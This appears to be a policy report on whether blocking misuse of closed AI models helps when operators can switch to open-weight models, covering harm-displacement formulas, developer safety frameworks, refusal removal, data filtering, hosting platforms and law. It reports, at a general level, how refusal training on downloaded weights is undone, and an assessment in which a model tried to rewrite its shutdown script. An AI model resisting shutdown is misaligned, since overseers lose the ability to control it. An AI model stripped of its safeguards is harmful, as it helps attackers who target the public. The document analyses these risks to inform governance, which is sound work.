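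The estimate for fraud is the least certain. AISI warns that its hacking results don't carry over to other abilities, and nobody seems to have compared how much money scammers make with different models. A convincing email is no harder to write than a news article, but keeping up a false romance for three months requires more consistency, and a weaker model may make mistakes that put the victim off. Lower prices could offset this by letting a scammer approach more people, and might even push *e* above 1.

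Attacks on poorly defended companies depend less on the model than on finding a victim with an old flaw or a default password. BOSSAI's agents got into several organisations this way, using modified open models on limited hardware. The attacker in South Korea did most of his work with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, although he had also used the stronger GLM-5.3. That suggests a cheap model was good enough for many of his targets. A better model would still have got into more organisations, so the range stops at 0.9.

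For long intrusions, results from the simulated network support two very different estimates of *e*. Kimi K3 finished the attack about one-sixth as often as the best closed models, which would put *e* near 0.15 if only a complete attack did any harm. It got 60 percent as far on average, which would put *e* at 0.6 if every step gave the attacker something valuable. The true value is probably in between, because an intruder may steal useful passwords long before reaching the main database. State-backed groups should do better than the test suggests, because a skilled team can take over whenever the model gets stuck. Attackers facing active defenders would do worse.

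The switching share therefore matters more for propaganda than for long intrusions. If everyone a provider blocked moved to an open-weight model, the block would prevent at most a tenth of the harm from propaganda, but between 40 and 80 percent of the harm from long intrusions. The estimate for intrusions could go out of date quickly, because GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks and GLM-5.3, released less than three months later, completed three.

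## What can still restrain a model whose weights are public

The estimates of *e* above mostly reflect what open-weight models can do, but an operator who switches to one may also face other obstacles. The developer may have delayed releasing the weights or kept dangerous material out of the training data. A hosting company may ban the operator, and a government may have set conditions for the release. Saxe and Uren expect these measures to do little. They are largely right about a team that has its own hardware and has already downloaded the model, but many operators aren't in that position.

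### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI has already applied its safety framework to gpt-oss, which it published in August 2025 as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Testing the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, only in the form OpenAI meant to publish would have shown little, because anyone could retrain it. OpenAI's researchers therefore fine-tuned it, as an attacker might, to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models.

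*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were already public, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could slightly extend what people could already do in biology. But even the retrained model stayed below the framework's High threshold, and the company published the weights.

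So a developer's framework can still cover some open-weight misuse. If the retrained model had reached the High threshold, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that survive retraining. Nobody has reliable ones, so OpenAI would probably have had to withhold the weights.

The developer gets only one chance to make this decision, however. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the updated model flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The test results also go out of date, because a better agent framework might make the same weights more capable than they were in OpenAI's tests.

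The results also depend on which attacker the testers imitate. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. OpenAI's team had far more skill and computing power than a small fraud crew, so its tests probably overstated what such a crew could have done with gpt-oss in 2025. The tests are less reassuring about an intelligence service that can spend years on a project.

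### Frameworks at other open-weight developers

Google, Meta and Nvidia also publish open-weight models and safety frameworks, but this doesn't show that any of them ever changed a release because of its framework. An operator blocked from Claude would most want the strongest open-weight models, which come from China. Alibaba and Moonshot don't seem to have published a comparable policy. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, four days after the British and American institutes reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

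On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that sorts each new model into one of three tiers for each risk it covers: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The table is based on 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | How the model compares with others | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Less risky than the strongest open-weight model | Normal safety assessment |
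| L2 | At least as risky as the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Stricter safeguards, tests without filters and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | On a par with the leading closed models or beyond them | Evidence of a safety margin below a "red line", an outcome DeepSeek considers unacceptable |

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will approve a model's online release and its downloadable weights separately, so it could offer a model online and never publish the weights. According to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), the company will also run tests on every model it plans to publish, without the filters that protect its own service.

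On paper, this covers more of the harm from automated misuse campaigns than Anthropic's framework does, because it includes hacking and manipulation, but fraud is again missing. The lowest tier's limit also rises whenever any company publishes a stronger open-weight model, which lets DeepSeek publish more capable models of its own without the committee's approval.

The policy is too new to have applied to a release. DeepSeek had already published V4.1-Flash, the model behind most of the attacks on Korean banks. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management and staff. 刘 notes that nobody yet knows whether such voluntary promises will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

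### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Z.ai helped write a more detailed set of rules in November, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Five of the contributors are from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, and three are from Z.ai. The document supplements a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek's policy refers to that general framework for its red lines.

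Tse and colleagues propose that developers sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights in full, but only if the risk would stay acceptable after someone had removed the refusals or retrained the model for harm. The developer releases a yellow model more slowly or more narrowly, for example to vetted researchers first, or through an online service while testing continues. The developer suspends the release of a red model.

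They also want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed developer can release a somewhat dangerous model and rely on filters and bans to catch people who abuse it. An open-weight developer can't choose its users, so it should judge the model by the most that a skilled and well-funded team could make it do. To find out, the developer should try to tamper with its own model before release, give outside auditors full access to the weights, and test again after any important change.

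The threshold also depends on how well society can cope. A model might be too dangerous to publish while most web servers have an unpatched flaw, but acceptable a year later, once the flaw is fixed. This makes sense, but Tse and colleagues give no numbers for it, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases that each look acceptable on their own.

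GLM-5.3 was released three months before the framework, so the framework didn't govern its release. Tse and colleagues cite that release as a good example because Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. But the whole delay was two weeks, and simple techniques still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests. Under the framework, Z.ai should have judged the model by what it could do without those safeguards. Tse and colleagues only make recommendations, though, which don't commit Z.ai to anything.

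### Why refusal training is easy to undo

A model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of words of text. Developers later train it to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples. This second stage mostly changes which requests the model complies with, and leaves its knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can therefore train the model to comply again without teaching it anything about hacking.

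Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes 2024 research by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. Users can also damage a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless data made models less safe.

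Removing a model's restrictions eliminates most of its refusals. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Someone who offers a modified version online claims that it still refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests, but that would hardly slow down a criminal, who can ask again. Tse and colleagues report evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between safeguarded and stripped models grows with model size.

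Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous". Sharing makes this harder because users can split the cost of removing the safeguards. Suppose a new technique raised that cost from $1,000 to $1 million. One well-funded group could still pay it and recover the money by selling copies to 2,000 criminals for $500 each. Raising the cost helps only if the few groups able to pay keep the modified model to themselves, as an intelligence service might.

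### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A more durable approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Researchers have considerably reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons this way. Tse and colleagues report that such models resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had tried to fix after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

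Filtering training data doesn't always work. OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and developers often publish too little about their methods to show why some attempts succeed and others fail. Filters also make mistakes. If a billion documents include a million dangerous ones, and a filter catches 99 percent of those but wrongly removes 1 percent of the rest, then 10,000 dangerous documents remain in the training data and the developer loses about ten million harmless ones. A user can also supply the missing information, for instance by letting the model search a library of technical papers.

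For automated misuse campaigns, the subject being filtered matters more than any of these problems. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science, and that it does little to change simple tendencies such as toxicity. Whether it can work for hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model trained on no text about software flaws would be no use to Hugging Face's security team. Z.ai also improved GLM-5.3 by training it on the task of finding flaws, which filtering its training text wouldn't have prevented. Filtering is even less suited to propaganda and fraud, because they depend on persuasive writing and there is no body of dangerous knowledge to remove.

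With tamper-resistant training, developers start from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and aim to tie the safeguards so closely to the rest of the model that removing them takes almost as much work as training a new model. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to erase the knowledge itself. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge instead of erasing it, and that researchers have recovered it with very little further training. They add that the usual tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

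Other researchers try to confine dangerous skills to a separate module that the developer can leave out of the published weights, which resembles the modular training work Amodei mentioned in July. If this succeeded, a company could keep a hacking module for vetted defenders and publish the rest. So far, researchers have shown it only in small models. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved hardware is also untested on the strongest models. Safeguards built into the weights may therefore become useful against biological weapons well before they help much against hacking, and they may never do much about propaganda.

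### Platforms that distribute the weights

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, the largest of which is Hugging Face. According to Stokel-Walker, in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. That is about 0.2 percent of the site's models, if the total was close to the 3.3 million counted in November. The number of users could be much larger or smaller than this suggests, because many uploads are copies of the same model in different formats and nobody has published how many criminals download them.

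Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that has only had its refusals removed doesn't clearly break this rule. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't make it a weapon. Security researchers have legitimate uses for such models because ordinary ones often refuse their requests.

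In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. It left up the same person's other uncensored models and several models that other people advertised for hacking, including one whose makers said they had tested it on ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain the difference. If it acts mainly on a model's name and description, an uploader can avoid removal by not mentioning hacking in either.

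Stricter enforcement would mostly affect beginners. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, points out that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering the results to everyone. A hacker like the one in Addis Ababa might not be able to remove them alone. He might instead find an altered copy on a less carefully run website, where the risk of hidden malware is presumably higher.

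A platform can also require users to identify themselves before downloading the most capable models. Tse and colleagues see identity checks by platforms and other intermediaries as one of the main controls left once a developer has given up its own. But the check fails once an approved user shares the files, and licence restrictions often disappear when someone modifies the model and uploads it again. Researchers can sometimes trace a modified copy to its original model, which could help investigators after an attack, though a careful uploader can hide the evidence.

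### Companies that run the models

Companies that run open-weight models for customers have more control than the websites that distribute the models, because they can read requests and close accounts. Several of the operators described earlier, including the man in Zhuhai and probably the attacker in South Korea, depended on such a company. Others hosted their own models, but the strongest open models are too large for most people to run at home.

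An assessment of DeepSeek's model gives some idea of how much a host's filters can change a model's behaviour. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no power to revise or veto the findings. ChinaTechNews reports that, in a test of whether the model would resist being switched off, it tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them. The test did not measure how often criminals succeed in misusing the model. Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026) adds that the August version was much safer than the April version, but that skilled attackers could undo the improvement because the weights are public.

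Bans by hosts would reduce the harm that survives a block on a closed model. Let *h* be the share of displaced harm that runs through hosted open-weight models, and *b* the fraction of it that the hosts stop for good. The surviving share of the original harm is then:

*s* × *e* × (1 − *h* × *b*)

If *s* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.6, the original block prevents 70 percent of the harm. If 60 percent of the displaced harm runs through hosts and they stop half of that, the total prevented rises to 79 percent. The value of *b* has to exclude operators who move to another host or buy their own hardware, which could be most of them because dozens of companies offer the same model.

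Hosts have shown little interest in using this power against hacking, and none refused Epoch AI's work on Firefox. A host also has a commercial reason not to be strict, because a customer it refuses can use the same open-weight model through a competitor that is cheaper or checks less, whereas Anthropic's customers can't get Claude's weights elsewhere.

Cloud companies that rent out bare processors see less of what their customers run, because processors running a hacking agent look much like processors running a customer-service bot. They may learn of an attack only when a victim or the police trace it back to them, but they can then switch the machines off. An operator who rents hardware therefore runs some risks he would avoid by owning it.

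### Legal duties in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of the laws that apply to open-weight releases. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains that the Act applies to any developer that makes a model available in the EU, even by uploading it to Hugging Face. It therefore covers Chinese companies. The Act exempts developers of models under free and open-source licences from most of its duties, unless the models pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that do must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

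De Gregorio complains that "free and open-source" is ambiguous, since most open-weight developers keep their training data secret. For the strongest models this hardly matters, because the exemption ends at systemic risk however one reads the phrase. It matters more whether a model counts as a systemic risk at all. The Act presumes so if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of training compute is

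*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Later Chinese models are larger, and some may have crossed it. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

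A code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Providers can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with the rules on systemic risk (European Union, 2025). Those who sign the chapter commit to writing a safety framework, so European law gives open-weight developers a reason to have one. But signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. De Gregorio, writing about a draft of the code, argues that several of its measures lose their purpose once weights are public, such as protecting the weights from theft and monitoring how people use the model.

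The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model. Z.ai might comply to keep its European customers, and Hugging Face would probably remove the files. Neither company could delete copies people had already downloaded. Tse and colleagues note that someone who modifies a model can become legally responsible for it if the changes significantly alter its capabilities or the systemic risk it poses. It is unclear whether that covers a person who removes a model's refusals without teaching it anything new, and that person may well be anonymous.

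California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It has no exemption for open weights, but it doesn't forbid a developer to release a dangerous model if the company has described its precautions truthfully and follows them. The law also covers foreign companies, but few Chinese models are likely to have used that much computing power, and California would find it hard to collect a penalty of up to $1 million from a company in China.

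A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release. It also ordered classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the review should cover. American developers can decline to take part, and Chinese developers have even less reason to join. The government can still test Chinese models once they are available, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and warn defenders about what it finds.

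Only the Chinese government can directly order DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Moonshot to hold back a model. So far its guidance on open weights has been mild. Tse and colleagues cite a framework from the national standards committee TC260, which calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can ignore all three. A binding Chinese rule on testing before release would do more than any of the Western laws to restrain the strongest open-weight models, but it would not affect models that have already been released.

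## What displacement means for thresholds in developer frameworks

Nothing reliably restrains a model once its weights are public, so developers of closed models have to decide how much open-weight models should affect their own thresholds. If they ignore these models, their safeguards may burden honest customers for little benefit. But if they always relax their safeguards to match, they may end up with none. Developers and researchers usually approach this decision in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

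### Marginal risk as a standard

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure for judging open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists its six steps. The assessor describes a specific threat, works out how serious it already is without open models, and examines how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

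The threat might be a state-backed team trying to break into a ministry. The assessor would ask what the team can do with the models it already has, how quickly the ministry patches its software, how much more the team could do with the new model, and whether the ministry could adapt in time.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much risk open models added beyond that of older technology. They also found that people who disagreed about misuse had often examined different steps in assessing the risk, under different assumptions. The same is true of the dispute over hacking with open-weight models. Uren focuses on what attackers can already get, while Toner focuses on how long defenders need to adapt.

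The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) adopts the concept and asks whether a release "counterfactually increases societal risk". Zhang warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is hard to establish. One developer might compare its model with GLM-5.3 as Z.ai published it, and another with a copy that has had its refusals removed and runs in a good agent framework. They could reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models.

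For closed models, the share of harm a block prevents, 1 − *s* × *e*, measures nearly the same thing, because offering the model without the block would add that same share.

### How small steps add up

Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in overall risk. Suppose developers may release any model that raises the yearly harm from hacking by no more than 5 percent over what existing models already make possible. If each release raises harm by the full 5 percent and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, yearly harm after *n* releases is 1.05ⁿ times its starting level.

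| Releases so far | Yearly harm (start = 100) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 265 | 5% | 165% |

Five companies that each released a model every three months would reach the last row in a year without any of them breaking the rule. They might not notice the increase, because ten runs on AISI's simulated network aren't enough to reliably distinguish a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time from one that succeeds 20 percent. A developer could therefore honestly report no measurable change after every release.

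Open and closed developers can also use each other's models as the baseline. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. If a closed developer relaxes its safeguards because a strong open model exists, the next open developer can argue that its model adds little to what the closed one already offers.

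A fixed baseline prevents this. When OpenAI assesses how much its models help with biological weapons, its baseline is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the best AI models of 2023. In the table, a rule that harm may never rise more than 25 percent above its starting level would stop the fifth release.

But a fixed baseline doesn't show what stopping that release would achieve, because the first four models would still be available. Withholding the fifth would prevent only the last few points of the increase. A developer needs the moving baseline to predict the effect of its own decision, and the fixed one to notice that the total has become unacceptable.

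A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for hacking by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyber operations, but the threshold doesn't give a baseline year for "existing." If an open-weight model had already removed a bottleneck, someone could argue that it no longer existed for a later closed model to remove. The threshold would then lapse without anyone deciding to relax it. There is no sign that OpenAI reads the phrase this way, but adding a baseline year would settle the matter.

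### Clauses about other developers' models

Several frameworks let a developer take other companies' models into account. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses with those in Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks, and with an exemption in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

| Document | What other developers' models can change | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
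| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards required, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The justification for going ahead when risk across the industry is high | Anthropic must publish the comparison and its role in the decision; the board and an oversight trust must approve if it plays a major role |
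| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether the company adopts the safeguards it recommends | Depends on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, 2025 | Whether a model reaches the highest threshold | The model must uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Whether a developer must protect a model's weights against theft | The model must be less capable than one that anyone can download |

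OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause drew immediate criticism, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's promise to remain "more protective than the other AI developer" is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. But the promise barely constrains OpenAI when the other developer's model is open-weight, because almost any safeguard on a closed model would be more protective.

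The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully is much stricter. If *s* × *e* is 0.5, half the harm survives a block, so removing the block doubles the harm. OpenAI could therefore meet this requirement only when *s* × *e* is close to 1. It probably isn't that high for long intrusions, which the framework covers. It may be for propaganda, but the framework doesn't cover propaganda.

OpenAI can also take other developers' models into account less visibly. Its internal Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" among other factors, including what safeguards other companies are known to use. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to say so publicly when this affects the decision. A rival's careless release could therefore lower the standard without OpenAI invoking its adjustment clause.

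Anthropic made a larger change when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It may therefore justify going ahead partly by citing risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

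In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. This goes into its Risk Reports, due every three to six months. GovAI notes that the reports let the company signal that industry-wide risk has become too high. Reporting this way is a sensible protection against the problem of small steps, because Anthropic has to present the total risk alongside any argument that its model adds little to it.

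Other companies' behaviour can also make Anthropic's obligations stricter. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can largely automate AI research, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to delay development as needed to meet a similarly high standard. But the framework has no threshold for hacking, fraud or propaganda, so none of these provisions governs when Claude's safeguards against such campaigns may change.

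No developer seems to have publicly invoked one of these clauses to weaken a safeguard. In July, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which others race past a developer that has paused, "has not yet arisen". The nearest case is gpt-oss, which OpenAI compared with rival open models before releasing it, but the release was permissible anyway because the model did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI required stronger safeguards when it placed Astra at the Critical level in September, although capable Chinese models were already public. OpenAI's adjustment clause may change when the company finishes rewriting its framework.

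### Two campaigns in the formula

Suppose a closed developer blocks 100 propaganda campaigns and 100 long intrusions into well-defended networks, all run by state-backed teams. As before, *r* is the share that get back onto the same model, and *D* is the extra harm that results when the controls slow down defenders, measured in campaigns. For each group, the number prevented in effect is:

100 × (1 − *r* − *s* × *e*) − *D*

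The table uses the earlier estimates, with *s* near the top of its range because these teams can afford their own hardware.

| Input or result | Mass propaganda | Long intrusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return share (*r*) | 0.1 | 0.1 | Guess, assuming strict enforcement |
| Switching share (*s*) | 0.8 (0.7 to 0.9) | 0.8 (0.7 to 0.9) | Guess from a few cases and from other kinds of crime |
| Relative effectiveness (*e*) | 0.95 (0.9 to 1) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | Judgement based on CopyCop and on simulated attacks |
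| Lag of open-weight models | Little or none that matters | 4 to 7 months | Guess for propaganda; hacking tests for intrusions |
| Prevented before subtracting *D* | 14 (0 to 27) | 58 (36 to 76) | Calculated |

Ten of the 14 propaganda campaigns are prevented because their operators give up, and only four because the substitute is weaker. A capability threshold is a poor tool here because one set at the ability to write passable news articles would restrict much better closed models without taking much away from CopyCop.

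The safeguards would also affect many honest people. Journalists, satirists and campaign staff write about the same subjects as propagandists, often in the same tone, so a filter strict enough to stop CopyCop would presumably stop some of them too. A usage policy can handle such cases better, because a provider can ban a network for impersonating local newspapers without deciding that the model has become dangerous. The provider may also learn which sites the network runs, a benefit the formula does not include.

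For long intrusions, 48 of the 58 prevented campaigns fail because the substitute model is weaker. That part of the benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up. If *e* rises steadily from 0.4 to 1 over the lag, it averages 0.7, and the block prevents an average of 34 percent of the harm. This adds up to about 1.4 months' worth of harm for a four-month lag and about 2.4 for a seven-month lag. After the lag, the block prevents only the 10 percent of harm that would have come from operators who give up.

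This probably understates the value of the delay, since it leaves out the flaws defenders fix in the meantime, and those fixes keep working after the lag ends. It also assumes that *e* rises steadily. In practice, *e* may jump when a company publishes a model like GLM-5.3, and may stay below 1 for a while even after open models match closed ones on tests, because open models have lagged further on long attacks than on short tasks.

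The threshold's time limit applies to a given level of capability, so the calculation starts again for each closed model released several months ahead of the open ones. A developer could therefore keep strict safeguards on its newest models while gradually relaxing them on older ones.

The burden on defenders makes the timing more important. When the model is new, the safeguards do more good than harm unless *D* exceeds 58. Once open-weight models match it, the safeguards do more harm than good if *D* exceeds 10. If *D* is between 10 and 58, the same filter can go from useful to harmful within months, even though its effect on defenders stays the same. Nobody has measured *D*, so developers can't tell exactly when this happens.

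Better estimates of *e* would help most with intrusions. Moving *e* from 0.2 to 0.6, with *s* at 0.8, changes the result by 32 campaigns, while moving *s* across its whole range, with *e* at 0.4, changes it by eight. For propaganda, the switching share matters more. Even so, a propaganda threshold prevents less at every value in these ranges than an intrusion threshold does under the most pessimistic estimate.

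### Keeping thresholds fixed

The simplest response to displacement is for a developer to keep the same thresholds and safeguards regardless of what others release. This prevents small reductions in safeguards from adding up, and it keeps the least careful developer from setting the standard for everyone. It also still stops operators who would give up rather than switch to an open model, and those who can't afford the hardware to run a large one.

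A fixed threshold also doesn't depend on anyone correctly interpreting a period without incidents. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an article on governing open-weight models, says the absence of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". This matters most for biological weapons, where wrongly concluding even once that a safeguard had become useless could do far more harm than years of unnecessary refusals.

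A developer that keeps to its thresholds spends money on safeguards that a competitor publishing weights without such precautions can spend on a better model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its research systems adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work requires. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. These measures mainly guard against models escaping during development, not against misuse by customers, but they give some idea of the expense and delay a strict threshold can cause.

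Fixed safeguards can also push honest customers away from monitored services. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because closed models refused to read its attack logs. If many security teams do the same, developers of closed models lose revenue and defenders lose time, while attackers keep using open models. This becomes a strong objection to fixed safeguards against hacking once open-weight models can run a whole hacking campaign.

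### Letting safeguards lapse

A developer could remove a safeguard once an open-weight model matches the capability it restricts. It makes little sense for Claude to refuse to help a hospital's security team with a task when criminals can use a downloaded model for the same task. The developer of a closed model can also restore the safeguard if misuse rises.

But whether a model "matches" the best closed models depends on which tasks are compared. GLM-5.2 came closer to them on short hacking tasks than on whole attacks. A developer that looked only at the short tasks would have removed its safeguards while they still denied attackers a considerable advantage. If *e* in the formula were still 0.7 at that point, lifting the block would bring back 34 of every 100 intrusions.

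Under a better rule, the developer would relax safeguards on a kind of campaign only once an open-weight model could complete whole campaigns of that kind about as often as the closed one, on hardware the likely attackers could afford. The developer should still check total risk against a fixed baseline, or a series of relaxations that each seem reasonable would recreate the problem in the first table. Even then, the rule is too risky for biological weapons, because nobody can safely wait to see whether relaxing the safeguards was a mistake.

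### Opening access to defenders

OpenAI argues that AI gives defenders a temporary advantage, which it calls a "defender's window". It wants governments to help defenders get advanced models before strong hacking abilities become widely available. It also wants developers, hosting companies and users to have a legal duty to secure the systems they control. Saxe's policy of wide access with monitoring goes further.

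Vetted access can greatly increase the net benefit of safeguards by reducing *D*. If the safeguards on a new model prevent 58 intrusions but slow defenders enough to cause harm equal to 30 intrusions, the net benefit is 28. If vetting cuts that harm to 10, the net benefit rises to 48, provided no attackers pass as defenders.

Some attackers will gain access by lying or by stealing a vetted company's account. Monitoring may then catch them too late to protect their victims, as happened with the espionage group GTG-20006, so Saxe's wider version of this policy depends on providers catching misuse much faster.

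Developers can keep thresholds and still give defenders more access. OpenAI already accepts trusted access and usage monitoring as possible ways to show that its safeguards are sufficient. A threshold can therefore require a developer to control a dangerous capability without requiring it to refuse everyone. This approach suits hacking better than propaganda, because defenders need to simulate attacks, while few people who fight propaganda need to mass-produce it.

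### Adding campaign automation to frameworks

According to Zhang, nearly all published frameworks have a threshold for hacking. Zhang cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as an example of what happens when a model crosses a high threshold, but Anthropic's framework has no hacking threshold. The company could have released the model to everyone without breaking a commitment of that kind.

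A threshold for automated campaigns would make such decisions more predictable. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its framework, and the company must publish them with a record of what changed. Developers could use simulated networks to test whether a model has reached the threshold, since these are a better measure of the ability to complete an attack than short puzzles are.

OpenAI has something close to this in a lower category of its framework, for capabilities it studies but doesn't yet track fully. It defines "long-range autonomy" as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including deceiving people if needed. For now, the category leads mainly to a report on safeguards against a misaligned model. It doesn't add safeguards against a customer who tells the model to attack someone.

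Propaganda and fraud fit OpenAI's criteria less well. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to achieve without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A propaganda network usually does its damage gradually, and neither CopyCop nor the known fraud cases come near OpenAI's standard for severe harm. If OpenAI lowered that standard, it could end up tracking many less dangerous capabilities and paying less attention to the most dangerous ones.

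Chinese developers differ in which risks they cover. DeepSeek's policy covers harmful manipulation, and Tse and colleagues' framework treats some large-scale persuasion as an unacceptable outcome. OpenAI also lists manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, although OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Developers can include propaganda in a framework, but the calculation above suggests that a threshold restricting closed models would prevent little of it.

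For hacking, the best policy is probably for Anthropic to add a threshold for automated intrusions, and for developers that reach such a threshold to give vetted defenders early access. They should relax the safeguards for other customers only when open-weight models can run comparable campaigns. Usage policies should continue to cover propaganda for now. Nobody has measured how much a stronger model increases a scammer's income, and a threshold for fraud would be premature until someone does.

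### Releasing weights and models far ahead of open ones

The case for thresholds is stronger when a developer is deciding whether to publish weights. A block on a closed model affects only that model's users, but a stronger open-weight model raises *e* for operators blocked by any closed developer. If a release raised *e* for long intrusions from 0.4 to 0.7, blocks that used to prevent 58 of every 100 campaigns would prevent only 34. The release would also help operators who had never tried a closed model.

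OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment, even if it already offers the model online. Governments have less guidance. Zhang writes that British and American bodies have recognised restrictions on publishing weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

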